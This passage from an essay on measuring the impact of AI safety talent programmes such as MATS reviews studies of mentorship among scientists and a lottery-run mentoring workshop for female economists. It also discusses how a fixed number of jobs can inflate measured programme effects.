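The NIH study compares people who got a particular kind of training with people who did not, but a trainee's supervisor may also matter. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) examined this in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, using records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The closest parallels in AI safety are a researcher's choice of doctoral supervisor and a fellow's choice of stream at MATS.

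Good mentors attract good students, so Ma and colleagues matched mentors who looked alike at the time on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, rather than comparing famous supervisors with unknown ones. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The researchers looked at students who graduated before the prize and assumed that the future winner already had an unusual ability that students could not see when they chose a mentor.

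Students of the future prizewinners were about five times as likely to win a prize themselves. After adjustment for other differences, their odds were 2.1 times as high (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.9). Their adjusted odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences were 1.4 times as high, with an interval from just over 1 to 2. The two- to fourfold rise given in the paper's summary is larger than these adjusted results support. However, the adjustment included the students' own citations, so if good mentoring leads to work that is cited more, the adjusted results leave out part of mentoring's effect.

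The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that employers saw little difference between them. This does not rule out other explanations, since a mentor who wins a major prize can nominate former students for prizes no matter how long ago they graduated.

For roughly the first ten years, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the other students, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. They overtook the others later, so a comparison after five years would have favoured the wrong mentors. MATS judges its fellows within months, and AI safety is too young for anyone to have followed its mentors' students for long. If research judgement takes a decade to show results, early publication counts could favour mentors who are good at helping fellows publish quickly.

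Students who worked on different topics from their mentor, and who wrote a smaller share of their papers with them, also did better. But a scientist who leaves research soon after a doctorate will have written most of their papers with their supervisor, so a high share may result from a short career rather than cause it. The finding is therefore weak grounds for advising fellows to avoid their mentor's research agenda.

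Everyone in this study had a mentor, and the outcomes were honours that very few scientists receive. The study therefore offers some support for choosing mentors carefully, but it can't show how many people mentoring brings into a field.

### A two-day workshop for economists

The American Economic Association tested mentoring by using a lottery to choose who attended a workshop for female assistant professors. Groups of four or five met with one or two senior women in their research area. Each participant got about an hour of comments on a paper or grant proposal, and panels discussed publishing, tenure (a permanent university post) and balancing work with family. At two days, the workshop was closer to office hours than to a fellowship, though the organisers hoped that the groups would stay in touch.

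Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 365 applicants to six workshops held between 2004 and 2014. The organisers had used a lottery to assign 202 of them to the workshop group and 163 to the control group. In the control group, 42 applied again and 28 of those got in, so the researchers used the original lottery to estimate the effect of attending. A study of the MATS waiting list would need the same approach. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

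| Outcome in 2018 | Estimated effect of attending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | +11 points | 0 to 22 points |
| Tenure at an institution in the world's top 50 | +9 points | 1 to 17 points |
| Tenure at an institution outside the top 200 | −12 points | −22 to −2 points |
| Tenure anywhere | −5 points | −17 to 6 points |
| Job outside academia | −10 points | −20 to 1 points |

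These are remarkable effects for two days, but several of the intervals include zero or nearly reach it. Earlier results looked stronger. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*, Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) reported that after five years the first group averaged three more publications per person than its controls. With all six groups, the estimate was 1.6 more publications before tenure. The two measures differ, but a programme that publishes results from its first cohort should probably expect later results to be weaker.

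More publications and grants accounted for almost half of the workshop's effect on tenure at the top 30 institutions. Ginther and colleagues think contacts, role models and knowledge of how the system works may explain some of the rest. This makes it more plausible that a short conversation with the right person can matter in AI safety too. But the economists already had doctorates and, in most cases, academic jobs. The workshop helped them stay and do better in a profession they had already entered, so it provides little evidence on whether office hours bring in newcomers.

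### When the number of posts is fixed

The workshop did not detectably increase the number of women with tenure. Participants were more likely to have tenure at leading institutions and less likely to have it at unranked ones. If a leading department has one post to fill and a participant gets it, another candidate does not, so the total number of economists does not rise. That may still be a success for a programme meant to help women, since the other candidate will often be a man.

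Suppose a field has 20 posts and 100 equally good candidates, and a programme trains 50 of them, chosen at random. Without the programme, each group of 50 would get about 10 posts. If training makes people more attractive to employers, the trained group might get 14 posts and the others 6. A perfectly run trial would then show an effect of 16 percentage points, with 28% of the trained group and 12% of the control group getting jobs, but the field would still have 20 people. Even the trained group would gain only 8 points compared with having no programme, because the other half of the measured effect comes from the control group's losses.

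The programme might still be worthwhile if it made the 14 better researchers, but a trial that counts jobs cannot show whether it did.

The NIH's doctors faced a better job market, because the number of faculty members at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005. A trainee who chose research therefore did not necessarily take someone else's place. The growth probably also made it easier for trainees to stay in research, which is a reason to expect less from similar training in a field with few openings. In AI safety, where fellowships seem to be training people faster than employers hire them, the effect measured on individual fellows could be much larger than the effect on the size of the field. The difference would be smaller for fellows who start organisations or fill posts that would otherwise stay empty.

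Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) later tried to allow for this in its own results. Instead of treating every job as a full success, it defined a unit roughly equal to the benefit of a top candidate appearing from nowhere and taking an average role at an effective animal charity. It credited its course with about five of these units by then. It based the 2021 figures on rough inferences from the course trial, and from 2022 it used interviews with participants who had found jobs. The unit is sensible, but the interviews again rely on people guessing what would have happened without the course.

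A trial can measure displacement directly if it varies how many people get help in each job market. An advice organisation could offer calls to most suitable applicants in some randomly chosen cities and to few in others, then check whether applicants who got no call did worse where more of their rivals got one. This works best with many separate markets. AI safety has only two main centres, and people often move to them for work, so such a trial would probably be too imprecise to be useful.
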